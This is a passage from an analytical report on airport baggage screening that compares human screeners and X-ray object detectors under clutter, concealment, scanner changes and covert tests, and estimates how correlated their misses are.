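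Buser thinks the limit could go up to 30 or 40 minutes. Her evidence supports some flexibility, but the freedom to stop limits what it can show about a fixed longer shift. People who felt their concentration slipping could leave, and on average they left after 35 minutes, so the long sessions in the data came from people who felt able to continue. An airport that made everyone work for 40 minutes might get a worse result.

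Differences between individual screeners accounted for about 10% of the variation in hits, while time on task, workload, time of day and date together accounted for 2%. Using data on 1.2 million projected threats at one airport, Buser calculated that a screener must see about 100 projected threats before the hit rate is reliable enough for even a rough division into stronger and weaker performers. Screeners who caught more projected threats also caught more in covert tests, so the scores carry over to real objects to some extent.

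### Several kinds of threat at once

Screeners search each image for guns, knives, bombs and many other items at once. To test how this affects performance, Tamaryn Menneer and colleagues had students search more than 5,000 X-ray images for metal weapons, for improvised explosives, or for both. The University of Southampton's *Why our brains make mistakes when looking for weapons* (2015) describes the work.

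The students with two kinds of target were slower, missed more targets and reported more that weren't there. Practice improved everyone's performance but didn't close the gap. Unlike with the prevalence effect, changing the cut-off can't fix this, because when misses and false alarms both go up, the person has become worse at telling threats from harmless objects.

Eye tracking suggested a reason. Students searching for one kind of target looked mostly at objects of a similar colour. When searching for two kinds, students directed a larger share of their looks at objects whose colour matched neither.

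Menneer suggested replacing the single screener with two specialists, one for metal weapons and one for explosives. The idea is sensible, but the participants were students, and the university's account doesn't give the size of the loss from searching for both at once. Professional screeners have far more practice and search for far more than two kinds of target. Lanes that automate decisions on explosives already divide the work to some degree.

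### Detectors on public test images

Most research on detectors uses public collections of labelled X-ray images. Researchers divide these images and calculate scores in different ways, so results from different papers are hard to compare. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by testing ten detectors on six collections under the same rules.

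On five of the collections, mean average precision was between 0.71 and 0.93 when a box had to overlap the human-drawn one by at least half. No design won everywhere. Three detectors had extra components that earlier researchers had designed specifically for X-ray images, and all three did worse than the general-purpose network underneath them on every collection. The components date from older networks, and Cani and colleagues suspect that they don't fit well with a modern one. (One of the five collections, PIDray, includes items that people had deliberately hidden, so its overall score isn't purely a measure of routine performance.)

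Scores were much lower on the sixth collection, EDS, which tests detectors on images from a different scanner than the one they were trained on. It contains images of specially packed bags from three scanners. Averaged over the six possible pairings of training and test scanner, the ten detectors scored between 0.42 and 0.65.

The new scanner may not explain the whole gap, because the collection also has different bags and objects, and Cani and colleagues give no score for training and testing on the same machine. Their results do show that the choice of training images made a difference. The best detector scored 0.70 on the second scanner's images after training on images from the third scanner, and 0.56 on the same images after training on images from the first.

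Scanners differ in colour, contrast and wear, and a network can come to depend on how one machine's images look. *ALDI-ray* (2025) tested a partial remedy, a method that adapts a detector to a new scanner without human labels for the new images. On EDS, it outperformed a detector trained only on the original machine's images. *CRaFT-XDet* (2026) still calls performance across different scanners "a critical challenge" for practical use.

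A change of site can change a detector's performance even if the scanner stays the same, because passengers at another airport or metro station carry different things. Huang and colleagues similarly criticize recognition models in general for doing very well only on images of about the same quality as their training set. An airport buying a detector should therefore want results from its own machines and traffic.

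The public collections may understate how well detectors can perform. Cani and colleagues tested on single flat images, but many checkpoint scanners provide a second view from another angle. *Dual-view X-ray Detection* describes a collection of 353,646 labelled objects, each shown in two views, and a network that uses both. Adding the second view improved detection by up to 24.7% for one difficult category.

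### From benchmark scores to missed threats

A mean average precision of 0.93 doesn't mean that a detector misses 7% of threats. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall for one category of object:

AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

where p(r) is the precision at recall r. The mean over all categories is the mean average precision.

Two knife detectors can have the same average precision but perform differently at a checkpoint, which has to pick one threshold. One detector might find 90% of the knives without a single wrong box, but never find the rest at any threshold. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and 0 beyond, so its average precision is 0.90. Another might be able to find every knife, but with one in ten of its boxes wrong at every threshold, so its average precision is also 0.90. At its lowest threshold, the second detector misses no knives, while the first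 still misses a tenth of them.

The position of the box also matters more in a benchmark than at a checkpoint. On OPIXray, which contains mostly knives, one detector scored 0.93 when its boxes had to overlap the labeled ones by half. When Cani and colleagues averaged over a range of stricter requirements, up to 95% overlap, the same detector scored 0.42 on the same images. A person opening the bag would find the knife nearly as easily with a loose box as with a tight one.

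A detector's precision depends heavily on the share of images that contain a threat. In the test by Huang and colleagues, about 26% of bags contained a prohibited item, and 62.6% of the detector's alarms were correct. If only one bag in 100 contained a prohibited item and the detector kept the same hit and false alarm rates, fewer than 5% of its alarms would be correct, and it would still miss 3.9% of the threats.

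Every image in OPIXray contains at least one prohibited item. A score from such a collection can include wrong boxes drawn next to real threats, but it does not show how many harmless bags the detector would stop. To estimate this, a buyer needs results from thousands of ordinary bags, at the threshold the airport intends to use. The study by Huang and colleagues uses an older kind of detector and a narrow mix of items, but it is still more informative on this point than the benchmarks.

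### General multimodal models

General multimodal models, which answer questions about images and text, could in principle recognise objects that nobody has labelled in X-ray images. That would be valuable because an ordinary detector finds only the categories in its training set. Their published results on baggage are weak so far.

In *OneFocus*, Wen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models with seven or eight billion parameters each. On PIDray, the models' F1, which combines precision and recall into a score out of 100, ranged from 12.5 to 22.6. The researchers then trained one of the models on their own collection of 52,124 X-ray images with written descriptions. Its F1 rose from 22.6 to 29.5 on PIDray, and from 46.1 to 66.0 on test images from that collection.

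The trained model was worse at marking where an object is. Its mean average precision on PIDray was 18.5 out of 100, while the specialist detectors of Cani and colleagues scored between 78 and 90. The comparison favours the specialists, which had learned from PIDray's own training images, whereas Wen and colleagues wanted to see how models cope with less familiar ones. But they acknowledge that their model often confuses overlapping items and places boxes imprecisely, which they attribute to such models favouring the general meaning of a scene over exact positions.

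The results also suggest that X-ray training can make up for a weaker starting model. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, answered 44.1% of questions about baggage images correctly before the training and 55.6% after it. The newer Qwen2.5-VL, without such training, answered 56.9% correctly but was well behind the trained LLaVA-1.5 at locating objects.

Wen and colleagues tested three small general models from 2025 or earlier. General models have improved a great deal since then, so the scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 could do at a checkpoint. No published test seems to cover those models on baggage images, and nobody has yet shown that one can match a specialist detector at a checkpoint. Researchers could test newer models on the benchmark from *Can a Second-View Image Be a Language?* (2025), whose eight tasks require reasoning across two views of the same bag.

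## How performance changes when someone tries to defeat screening

Evidence on deliberate attempts to defeat screening comes from two kinds of test. Researchers have tested detectors on collections of specially prepared images, while airports and government auditors have tested screeners by sending people through checkpoints with prohibited items. The tests have little in common, so a drop in performance on one is hard to compare with a drop on the other.

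### Detectors and imitation objects

In 2019, Gaus and colleagues built an adversarial set of 400 images of packed bags. Half show a real threat, and half show a harmless piece of metal that resembles a firearm in the image. The team trained six detectors, a smaller and a larger version of each of three designs, on two image collections in turn. One collection showed cabin bags that researchers had packed, and the other came from metro checkpoints.

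On ordinary images from the cabin-bag collection, the most accurate detector caught 99.87% of threats and raised no false alarms. On the adversarial set, the same detector caught 162 of 200 real threats (81.0%) and raised false alarms on 23 of 200 harmless bags containing imitation objects (11.5%).

Across all the trained detectors, false alarms ranged from 5% to about 21%. The paper presents the 5% as a promising sign, but the detector that achieved it caught only 40.5% of the threats. Sensitivity and criterion, which follow from the published rates, show what happened:

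| Detector on the adversarial set | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate on ordinary cabin bags | 81.0% | 11.5% | 2.08 | 0.16 |
| Most hits | 85.5% | 20.95% | 1.87 | −0.12 |
| Fewest false alarms | 40.5% | 5.0% | 1.40 | 0.94 |

The detector with the fewest false alarms was the worst of the three at telling real threats from imitations. It raised few false alarms because it rarely classified anything as a threat.

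It would be easy to blame the imitation objects for the whole decline, but they can't explain the fall in hits. They were in the other 200 images. What the two halves shared was a new scanner, from a different manufacturer than either of the scanners behind the training images, and a new set of bags. The training images clearly mattered too. Averaged over the six detectors, hits on the same 200 threats were 79% after training on cabin bags and 59% after training on metro images. (The metro collection also lacked one of the three threat categories.)

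Still, a new scanner doesn't always reduce accuracy this much. When Gaus and colleagues trained detectors on cabin bags and tested them on metro images, the best mean average precision was 0.85, almost the same as the 0.86 for detectors trained on metro images. The third scanner may have been unusually different, or its bags may have been harder to screen. The scoring was also strict, because a detection counted only if its box overlapped the human-drawn one by at least 0.7, so some of the misses may be threats that were found but boxed imprecisely.

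The rise in false alarms has a similar problem. With A for the original scanner and C for the new one,

F_C(imitation) − F_A(ordinary) = [F_C(imitation) − F_C(ordinary)] + [F_C(ordinary) − F_A(ordinary)]

The left side is the measured rise of 11.5 percentage points. The first bracket is the effect of the imitation objects, and the second is the effect of the new scanner and bags. Separating the two effects would require images of ordinary harmless bags from scanner C, which the set doesn't contain. The imitation objects probably account for much of the rise, since detectors draw boxes around them in the published examples.

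The study also did not test human screeners, who might mistake the same piece of metal for a gun or notice something about it that the software missed.

When an imitation object causes a false alarm, the direct result is a wasted search, not a missed threat. If one harmless bag in 100 happened to contain such an object, an 11.5% false alarm rate on those bags would add only about a tenth of a percentage point to the overall rate. More searches would be wasted if people deliberately brought many imitation objects, and the extra false alarms could strengthen the cry-wolf effect.

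### Detectors and hidden threats

Later work has paid more attention to threats that are hard to see, which matter more for security because they lead to misses. Cani and colleagues compared ten detectors using six image collections, two of which sort their test images in a way that helps in studying these threats.

OPIXray sorts its images by how much other objects overlap the threat. Mean average precision was 0.01 to 0.05 lower with severe overlap than with slight overlap, depending on the detector. PIDray has a group of 5,055 test images in which people had deliberately hidden the prohibited item. Detectors scored 0.11 to 0.20 lower on these than on the easy images. Most detectors scored about as well on PIDray's group of images with more than one prohibited item as on the easy ones.

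Deliberate hiding therefore seems to reduce detectors' performance much more than ordinary overlap does. The comparison is rough, since OPIXray contains mostly knives and PIDray has twelve categories of item. But within PIDray, all ten detectors did worst on the hidden items.

A detector that works well on overlapping items may not work well on hidden ones. The detector with the highest score under severe overlap (0.921) scored 0.741 on the hidden items, behind four of the others. The X-ray-specific components didn't help here either. Adding the one designed for partly covered objects lowered the underlying network's score under severe overlap from 0.852 to 0.773.

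These scores are averages over a prepared collection, and an attacker has no reason to keep to its mix of easy and hard items.

The detectors in Cani and colleagues' comparison are several years newer than those of 2019, but the problem remains unsolved. *DERA* (2026), a paper on a new detection method, reports that the field has moved towards locating objects precisely "under clutter, concealment, and limited foreground evidence". It says recent detectors handle overlap better but leave open how best to use an object's edges when only weak or broken traces of it are visible.

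Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *X-Adv*, showed that physical means can also make detectors miss prohibited items, including on a commercial X-ray system.

### Screeners in covert tests

The best public evidence on screeners comes from covert tests, in which an airport or authority sends someone through the checkpoint with a real prohibited item. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,184 such tests of 474 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. They left out tests in which the item was on the person, so the results concern bags. The X-ray machines had no automatic explosives detection to help the screeners.

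Screeners caught the item in 79% of the tests. They did better on threats that the airport's system projected into images of passengers' bags, for which the average hit rate rose to about 90% over the four years. The researchers warn that a screener who catches 90% of projected threats shouldn't be expected to catch 90% of real ones.

Projected-threat scores still predicted who would do better. For each covert test, the researchers calculated the screener's hit rate on projected threats in the half-year before and after it. In their statistical model, a screener whose hit rate was one standard deviation higher had 1.46 times the odds of passing, where the odds are the chance of catching the item divided by the chance of missing it. Given the average pass rate of 79%, this means a pass rate of roughly 85% for a screener one standard deviation above the mean and 72% for a screener one standard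 deviation below.

This settles whether projected-threat scores correlate with covert test results, a question earlier research had left open. In 2017, Stephen Mitroff and colleagues found a modest correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another.

The difficulty of the test mattered far more than the screener's projected-threat score. The airport's quality control team rated each test on a three-step scale. Compared with the easiest tests, the odds of passing were about a third as high for the middle group (odds ratio 0.34) and about an eighth as high for the hardest (0.12). If screeners caught 90% of the items in the easiest tests, the model would predict that they caught 75% in the middle group and 52% in the hardest. To offset the difference between the easiest and hardest tests, a screener's projected-threat score would have to be more than five standard deviations higher, which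 no real screener could achieve.

This may exaggerate the effect of difficulty. The team went over each test's outcome with the screeners and then rated the difficulty again from the X-ray image. People who know that a screener missed something may judge the test harder than they otherwise would. Even so, the overall 79% clearly depends on how many hard tests the airport chose to run.

Some projected images have visible flaws that give them away, which may help explain the gap between covert tests and projected threats. Screeners may also come to recognize the stored images. Each of the airport's two libraries held about 1,000 images, showing about 250 objects from four angles, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the images a year. The average screener saw 345 projected threats every half-year, so someone who worked there for all four years would have seen each object about five times.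 Buser and colleagues list both familiarity and real improvement as possible reasons scores rose, but their data can't separate the two.

Neither measure includes false alarms, so the lower hit rate in covert tests could come from lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion for reporting a threat, or both.

### Official covert tests in the United States

Press reports of American government tests describe much worse results. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover teams had got weapons or explosive materials past the TSA in 95% of attempts (cited in Good Morning America, 2017). After another round of tests, Fortune (2017) reported a source's estimate that the failure rate was "in the ballpark" of 80%.

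The American failure rate of 80% can't reliably be compared with the European hit rate of 79%, so it doesn't show that American checkpoints missed nearly four times as many threats. Both American figures were leaked, and neither the number of tests nor a description of the items has been published. The figures also measure something different from the European rate. In *TSA: Security Gaps*, Roth (2015), then inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, told Congress that his auditors had tested "the system as a whole". The failures included technology and procedures as well as human error.

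According to *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA's Security Operations* (Bumgardner, 2019), the 2015 tests examined the screening of passengers' bodies, not their bags. They covered the scanners that look for objects under clothing, the scanners' recognition software, and the officers who dealt with its alarms. The 2017 tests, at 20 airports, covered checkpoint equipment and screeners more generally.

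Officials' public statements about the tests are vague but consistent. Roth called the 2015 results "disappointing and troubling" and said they were the same at all eight airports. The auditors who carried out the tests had no special knowledge or training, so they represented a relatively unskilled adversary. Bumgardner said the inspector general's findings matched those of the TSA's own tests. For checked bags, tests in 2014 found no improvement since 2009, despite $540 million spent on equipment and $11 million on training.

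The 2014 tests also exposed limits on what the TSA could learn from a failure. The agency had no process for finding out why equipment had failed a test, and it couldn't independently check whether its explosives detectors were working to the required standard. A failed covert test identifies a threat that got past every person and machine that examined it, but without a record of what the detector and the screener each did, the agency can't tell whether both misjudged the image.

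GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by Congress's audit office, questioned the quality of the tests that TSA officials ran at their own airports, including whether the tests were truly covert. Screeners who recognise a tester will look harder. The TSA reviewed its programme and concluded that its results, including those from tests by headquarters staff, were not reliable enough for national analysis. In 2020, it introduced a new process for measuring detection rates over time and finding the causes of failures. GAO also found that TSA inspectors had referred nine vulnerabilities since 2015 to a special process for fixing them, and that the process had formally resolved none of them by September 2018.

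No official rates have come out since. The inspector general finished another round of undercover checkpoint tests and issued the final report in November 2025. According to *A security warning, buried* (CBS News, 2026), the department classified a key finding as Top Secret and limited access to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. In March 2026, the inspector general still listed the recommendations as unresolved.

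The official tests are good evidence that American checkpoints have repeatedly failed when someone tried to smuggle items through, but they give almost no indication of how much of that failure came from people misreading images.

### What makes an image hard for a screener

Experiments can isolate the effect of the image by varying nothing else. Researchers generally attribute the difficulty of a baggage image to three factors: how unusual the view of the threat is, how much other objects overlap it, and how complex the bag's contents are. Adrian Schwaninger and colleagues developed software that estimates all three from the image, and its estimates predict how well people detect threats.

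Mendes, Schwaninger and Michel (2013) measured the combined effect of overlap and complexity in *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used*. They showed four groups of 20 certified screeners the same 96 bags, each with and without a threat. Two groups saw bags with a laptop inside, and two saw the bag and the laptop separately. In each pair, one group had a single view and the other could look at five views from slightly different angles, as a moving sequence or one at a time.

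The researchers scored detection with A′, a relative of d′ that doesn't assume bell curves. When the hit rate H is at least as high as the false alarm rate F,

A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

A′ is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance. The hypothetical screener with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.05 has an A′ of about 0.96.

Leaving the laptop in the bag made detection much worse. Mendes and colleagues withheld the detection scores for security reasons but published effect sizes. Whether the laptop was in the bag explained 59% of the variation in scores left after accounting for the other factors. By convention, anything above 14% is a large effect. The number of views explained about 6%. Leaving the laptop in the bag also reduced detection more for some categories of threat than for others.

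Extra views helped a little but didn't make up for the clutter. Screeners with five views of a full bag did far worse than those with one view of the bag and laptop separated. The five-view group also took longer in total, even though they had a third fewer images to inspect.

A′ takes false alarms into account, so the result suggests a real loss of sensitivity. A change of criterion is unlikely to explain the missed threats, because people are normally readier to report a threat when threats are more frequent. Half of the images contained a threat when the laptop stayed in the bag, compared with a third when it was separate.

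The experiment can't show how much of the drop in performance came from overlap and how much from complexity, since a laptop adds to both. It also used only two-dimensional images. The researchers thought CT might reduce the problem but didn't test it, and many American screening lanes still use the older two-dimensional machines.

Unfamiliarity is harder to measure. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* notes that many objects look very different in an X-ray image than in reality, and that screeners need initial and repeated computer-based training to detect them well. A person who knows what an object looks like may therefore fail to recognise it on the screen. The rest of the bag offers few clues. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* points out that a bag has less structure than a medical scan or most everyday scenes,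 so screeners have few expectations about where anything should be.

Seeing the same stored threats many times gives screeners practice at recognising those threats, but an adversary can bring a different one. This may partly explain why screeners did worse in the covert tests, although Buser and colleagues didn't measure how familiar the test items were.

### Comparing screeners and detectors

| Disturbance | Screeners | Detectors | Likely effect |
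|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap and clutter | Large loss of sensitivity | Precision score 0.01–0.05 lower under severe overlap | Hurts both |
| Deliberate hiding | 79% of items caught in covert tests, with far fewer in harder tests | Precision score 0.11–0.20 lower | Hurts both |
| Unfamiliar threats | Detection depends on training | Ordinary detectors find only the categories they have learned | Probably hurts both |
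| Imitation objects | Not tested by Gaus and colleagues | False alarms on 5–21% of such bags | Shown only for detectors |
| A different scanner | No comparable result | Scores vary widely with the training scanner | Shown only for detectors |
| Rare threats | More misses and fewer false alarms | No change at a fixed threshold | Mainly hurts screeners |
| Attacks on the software | Depends on whether the visible image changes | More misses | Mainly hurts detectors |

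Overlap and hiding are the tactics most likely to hurt both people and software, because they reduce the information in the image that both depend on. The studies don't establish that overlap hurts people more than software, although the table seems to show this. Mendes and colleagues tested screeners on whole bags with and without a large electronic device, using a measure that counts false alarms on harmless bags. Cani and colleagues tested detectors on different knives under different amounts of overlap, using a measure that scores bounding boxes, and every image in that collection contained a threat. On either set of images, overlap might reduce a screener's and a detector's performance by the same amount.

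The best detector of 2019 caught 81% of real threats in the adversarial set, and European screeners caught 79% in covert tests. These figures come from different bags, scanners and mixtures of threats, so their closeness is a coincidence.

Attacks on the software can also affect the screener. Some image changes designed for software also influence people, and a physical attack changes what is in the bag, so the screener sees a different image.

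Gaus et al. and Cani et al. tested only software, while Mendes et al. tested only people. For a matched comparison, researchers would scan the same bags on one machine, with and without the disturbance, and have both screeners and a detector judge all the scans. They would need to include harmless bags as well as threats to distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a change in criterion.

Average hit rates don't show whether a screener and a detector missed the same threats. Researchers would have to compare their decisions image by image to find out.

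## Whether screeners and detectors misjudge the same images

No published study seems to have had screeners and a detector judge the same baggage images both with and without a disturbance. Gaus and colleagues tested only software on their adversarial set. Huegli and colleagues measured how a detector's false alarms and miscues affect the airport screeners who see them. Their results don't show whether screeners and the detector misjudge the same bags when each judges alone.

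Huang and colleagues come closest to a direct answer, having compared screeners' recorded decisions with a detector's output on 33,819 airport images. The images cover only routine traffic, and most of the prohibited items in them are power banks. However, the screeners made their decisions before the detector ran, so its output can't have influenced them.

### Measuring agreement on errors

Two accurate judges agree on most images even if they have nothing in common, because both are usually right. Error consistency corrects for this. Researchers record whether each judge was right or wrong on each image, and then calculate Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement beyond chance:

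κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of images that both judges got right or both got wrong. Chance agreement is the share expected if their errors were independent, which is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) for judges with accuracies p₁ and p₂. A kappa of 1 means they err on exactly the same images, 0 means their errors overlap as much as chance predicts, and a negative kappa means they tend to err on different images.

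Suppose two judges are each right on 90% of images. By chance, they would both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, proved that for equally accurate judges, a kappa of 0.5 is what we would expect if one judge had copied half of the other's results and produced the rest independently.

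Kappa is harder to interpret when one judge is more accurate than the other. The less accurate judge makes more errors, so the two can't err on all the same images, and kappa can't reach 1. If one judge is perfect, kappa is 0 however the other performs. Kappa estimates are also imprecise. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval could still be 0.2 wide with 400 images, which is about as large as the differences researchers usually want to detect.

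### Shared errors at a real checkpoint

Huang and colleagues sorted every bag by what the screener and the detector had each decided and by what a security expert later judged to be right:

| | Bags with a prohibited item | Harmless bags |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 7,448 | 19,495 |
| Only the screener right | 339 | 4,473 |
| Only the detector right | 840 | 745 |
| Both wrong | No row in the published table | 479 |

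Screeners were right on 93.9% of the bags and the detector on 84.4%, so by chance they would both be right or both be wrong on 80.2%. They actually were on 27,422 bags, or 81.1%. Kappa is therefore only about 0.05, out of a maximum of about 0.52 given their different accuracies.

This overall figure is a poor guide to whether the same images are hard for both the screeners and the detector, because it also depends on their thresholds for flagging a bag. The screeners were reluctant to stop bags, and 41% of their errors were misses, compared with only 6% for the detector, which raised alarms readily. Raising the detector's threshold would remove much of the difference between their errors without changing which images are hard for either. Looking at harmless bags and threats separately is more informative.

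On the harmless bags, kappa is 0.08, with a ceiling of 0.35. Screeners wrongly stopped 1,224 of these bags and the detector wrongly stopped 4,952. If their errors were independent, both would have wrongly stopped about 241 of the same bags, but they did so for 479. Chance variation can't explain the gap, since its standard deviation is about 14 bags. The detector raised an alarm on 39% of the harmless bags that screeners had wrongly stopped and 19% of those they had correctly cleared.

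Screeners and the detector misjudge the same images about twice as often as expected by chance, but most errors are made by only one of them. Screeners correctly cleared nine out of ten of the bags on which the detector raised a false alarm. This supports combining the two judgements, at least for false alarms.

The table records decisions about whole bags, so some of the 479 shared errors may be coincidences in which the screener and the detector flagged different objects, such as a bottle and a charger. The expert's mistakes could also inflate the count, because if the screener and the detector both stopped a bag for a real prohibited item that the expert overlooked, the table would list their correct decisions as a shared error. The table also pools decisions from more than 100 screeners, some of whom may share many more errors with the detector than others do.

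### The threats that both judges cleared

The empty cell in the table, for threats that both judges cleared, matters most for security because those threats get through. Screeners missed 840 of the 8,627 recorded threats and the detector missed 339. If those misses were independent, both would have missed about 33 of the same threats (840 × 339 / 8,627). The estimate rises to 38 if the threats missing from the table are added to both judges' misses and to the total. The table implies that they missed none of the same threats, which would make kappa on the threats −0.06. But their false alarms coincide twice as often as chance predicts, so it is very unlikely that they had no misses in common.

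A simpler explanation is that nobody found the threats that both judges missed. Huang and colleagues count both judges as correct on all 19,495 bags that both cleared. The expert reviewed these decisions, but would have had little reason to suspect a bag that both judges had cleared, and had only the same kind of X-ray image to go on. Somebody would have had to open a sample of those bags to find any threats that both judges missed.

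Any threats that both miss are also likely to include the most dangerous items. The detector raised alarms only for common items such as power banks, so when a screener overlooked a knife, the detector would usually have cleared the bag too, unless something else in it set off an alarm. Screeners stopped 144 bags for knives and other rare items. If they caught 90% of such items, another 16 got past both the screeners and the detector. If they caught 70%, about 62 did.

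### Two combination rules on the same bags

Huang and colleagues report that Reject-priority, a rule under which either judge can stop a bag, caught 100% of prohibited items. But their count of prohibited items includes only those that at least one judge stopped, so the cell for items both judges missed is empty. The rule stops every item in that count, so it would score 100% with any two judges, even if they decided by tossing coins.

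If the two judges' misses were independent, the true hit rate would be about 99.6%. If their misses overlap more than chance would predict, the rate would be lower, and the published data do not put a lower limit on it.

The other rule, Clear-priority, stops a bag only if the detector raises an alarm and a screener then upholds it. Huang and colleagues report 8,288 correct joint rejections under this rule, but that is the number of threats the detector flagged on its own, including 840 that screeners cleared. In the recorded decisions, the detector and screeners both rejected only 7,448 threats. The hit rate is therefore 86.3% instead of the reported 96.1%, and the rule would have missed 1,179 threats rather than 339.

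The reported figure could be right only if every screener who cleared one of those 840 bags changed their mind on seeing the alarm. Some might, but the study didn't show alarms to anyone.

| | Reported hit rate | Hit rate from recorded decisions | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners alone | 90.3% | 90.3% | 4.9% |
| Detector alone | 96.1% | 96.1% | 19.7% |
| Reject-priority | 100% | Unknown | 22.6% |
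| Clear-priority | 96.1% | 86.3% | 1.9% |

The false alarm rates follow from the published counts. The 86.3% is an upper limit, as are the hit rates of the screeners and the detector.

Each rule can be compared with telling a screener who works alone to be more or less suspicious. At Clear-priority's false alarm rate of 1.9%, that screener would catch about 81% of threats if the bell curves for threats and harmless bags have equal spreads, or 85% if their spreads differ as much as they did in earlier baggage research. Clear-priority catches slightly more, at 86.3%. Reject-priority is harder to judge. At its false alarm rate of 22.6%, a screener alone would catch roughly 97–99% of threats, so the rule's advantage depends almost entirely on how many threats the screener and the detector both miss, which is unknown.

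Both rules save work, since screeners would look at only 61% of the images under Reject-priority and 39% under Clear-priority. They save less time than reported, because Huang and colleagues counted an image twice if both the detector and a screener examined it. The reported averages are 8.1 and 6.0 seconds per image, but the times per bag are 13.0 and 8.4 seconds, compared with 21.2 for screeners alone.

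### How correlation multiplies joint misses

An overlap that looks small can matter a great deal when misses are rare. Strigini and colleagues, in their work on breast X-rays, wrote the chance of a joint miss as the product of the two miss rates plus a covariance. With the covariance written in terms of a correlation, the formula is

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + r√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the judges' misses.

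Suppose a hypothetical screener misses 10% of threats and a detector misses 4%. If their misses are independent, r is 0 and 0.10 × 0.04, or 0.4%, of threats get past both. If r is 0.3, the second part of the formula adds 0.3 × 0.059, or about 1.8 percentage points, so about 2.2% get past both. Out of 1,000 threats, that is about 22 instead of 4. The highest possible r for these miss rates is 0.61, where the screener misses everything the detector misses and the joint miss rate is 4%, the same as for the detector alone.

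Improving both the screener and the detector doesn't remove the problem of correlated misses. Suppose training and new software cut their miss rates to a tenth, to 1% and 0.4%. If the misses are independent, the joint miss rate falls to a hundredth, or one threat in 25,000. If the correlation between misses, r, stays at 0.3, the joint rate falls only to about an eleventh, or roughly one threat in 520. In that case, a safety case that multiplies the two miss rates would understate the joint miss rate by a factor of 48.

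On Huang and colleagues' harmless bags, the correlation between the judges' errors is 0.11, slightly higher than kappa because the judges have different error rates. If misses were correlated as strongly as false alarms, about 117 threats would have passed both judges, and the true hit rate of Reject-priority would be 98.7%. But there is no particular reason why the two correlations should be equal, because false alarms depend on which harmless objects look suspicious, and misses on which threats are hard to see.

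Airports could measure the correlation between screeners' and detectors' misses without much new work. The European airport in Buser and colleagues' study ran 1,184 covert tests, and its screeners missed 21% of the items. If an airport kept the X-ray images from a similar series, it could run a detector on them afterwards. With a detector that missed 4% of the items, the expected number missed by both would be about 10 if the misses were independent and about 38 if their correlation were 0.3, a difference that would be easy to see. With only 200 tests, the expected numbers would be about 2 and 6, and chance could easily obscure the difference.

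### Evidence from ordinary photographs

Researchers have measured error consistency far more often on photographs of everyday objects than on security images. The most careful recent experiment is in Klein, Brendel and Wichmann's *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (2026). They showed people photographs of eight kinds of object, such as dogs and boats, for between 8 and 267 milliseconds, and ran ten neural networks on the same photographs. They added noise or blur because the networks made almost no errors on clean photographs.

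Kappa between people and networks never exceeded 0.4. At every exposure time, the networks had less in common with people than people had with each other. Neither the design of a network nor its training made a reliable difference, apart from the similarity that comes with being more accurate. (The team had suspected that people and networks might start out alike and diverge only when people had time to think, but shorter exposures did not bring them closer.)

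At the shortest exposure, people could hardly see the pictures and were guessing, so kappa was about 0. Random errors like these lower kappa, which may help explain the low figure at the airport. Some of a screener's errors are presumably caused by lapses of attention rather than by difficult images, and an image that a tired screener gets wrong is no harder than usual for the software. A second judge is also best at catching errors caused by lapses.

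In the same study, one pair of networks had a kappa of 0.67 on clean photographs they had not seen in training, but 0 on clean photographs from the training collection. A kappa measured on one collection of images may therefore not hold for another. A detector's overlap with screeners could likewise change when an airport installs it on an unfamiliar scanner, so results from a test on the developer's images might not apply there.

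Flaws in the answer key had only a small effect on measured agreement between people. In an earlier experiment, people had misclassified 788 undistorted pictures at least once, and at least 74 of these were ambiguous or badly labelled. Removing such pictures lowered the average kappa between people only from 0.43 to 0.40. This is mildly reassuring about the expert's labels in the airport study, although an overlooked threat is a more serious labelling error than an ambiguous picture of an animal.

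Other comparisons show a similar pattern. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted photographs, compares people with several families of vision models. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compares people with four multimodal models at telling real images from synthetic legal evidence. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compares people and models on oversight tasks such as checking facts and spotting unsafe plans by AI agents. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) uses noisy photographs.

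| Source | Measure | Human and machine | Two machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, harmless bags | Correlation of errors | 0.11 | Not tested |
| *LAION-C* | Kappa | 0.15–0.45 | Not comparable |
| *Can You Trust What You See?* | Correlation of errors | 0.26–0.34 | 0.66–0.84 |
| Shi and colleagues | Correlation of errors | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Correlation of underlying evidence | About 0.4 | 0.65–0.75 |

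None of these tasks involves searching a cluttered bag for a rare object, so the numbers can't replace a measurement at a checkpoint. But in every comparison, people's and machines' errors overlap more than chance would predict. In the three comparisons that also report the overlap between two machines, the machines' errors overlap considerably more with each other than with people's. A correlation of 0.3 between screeners' and detectors' errors on baggage images would not be surprising.

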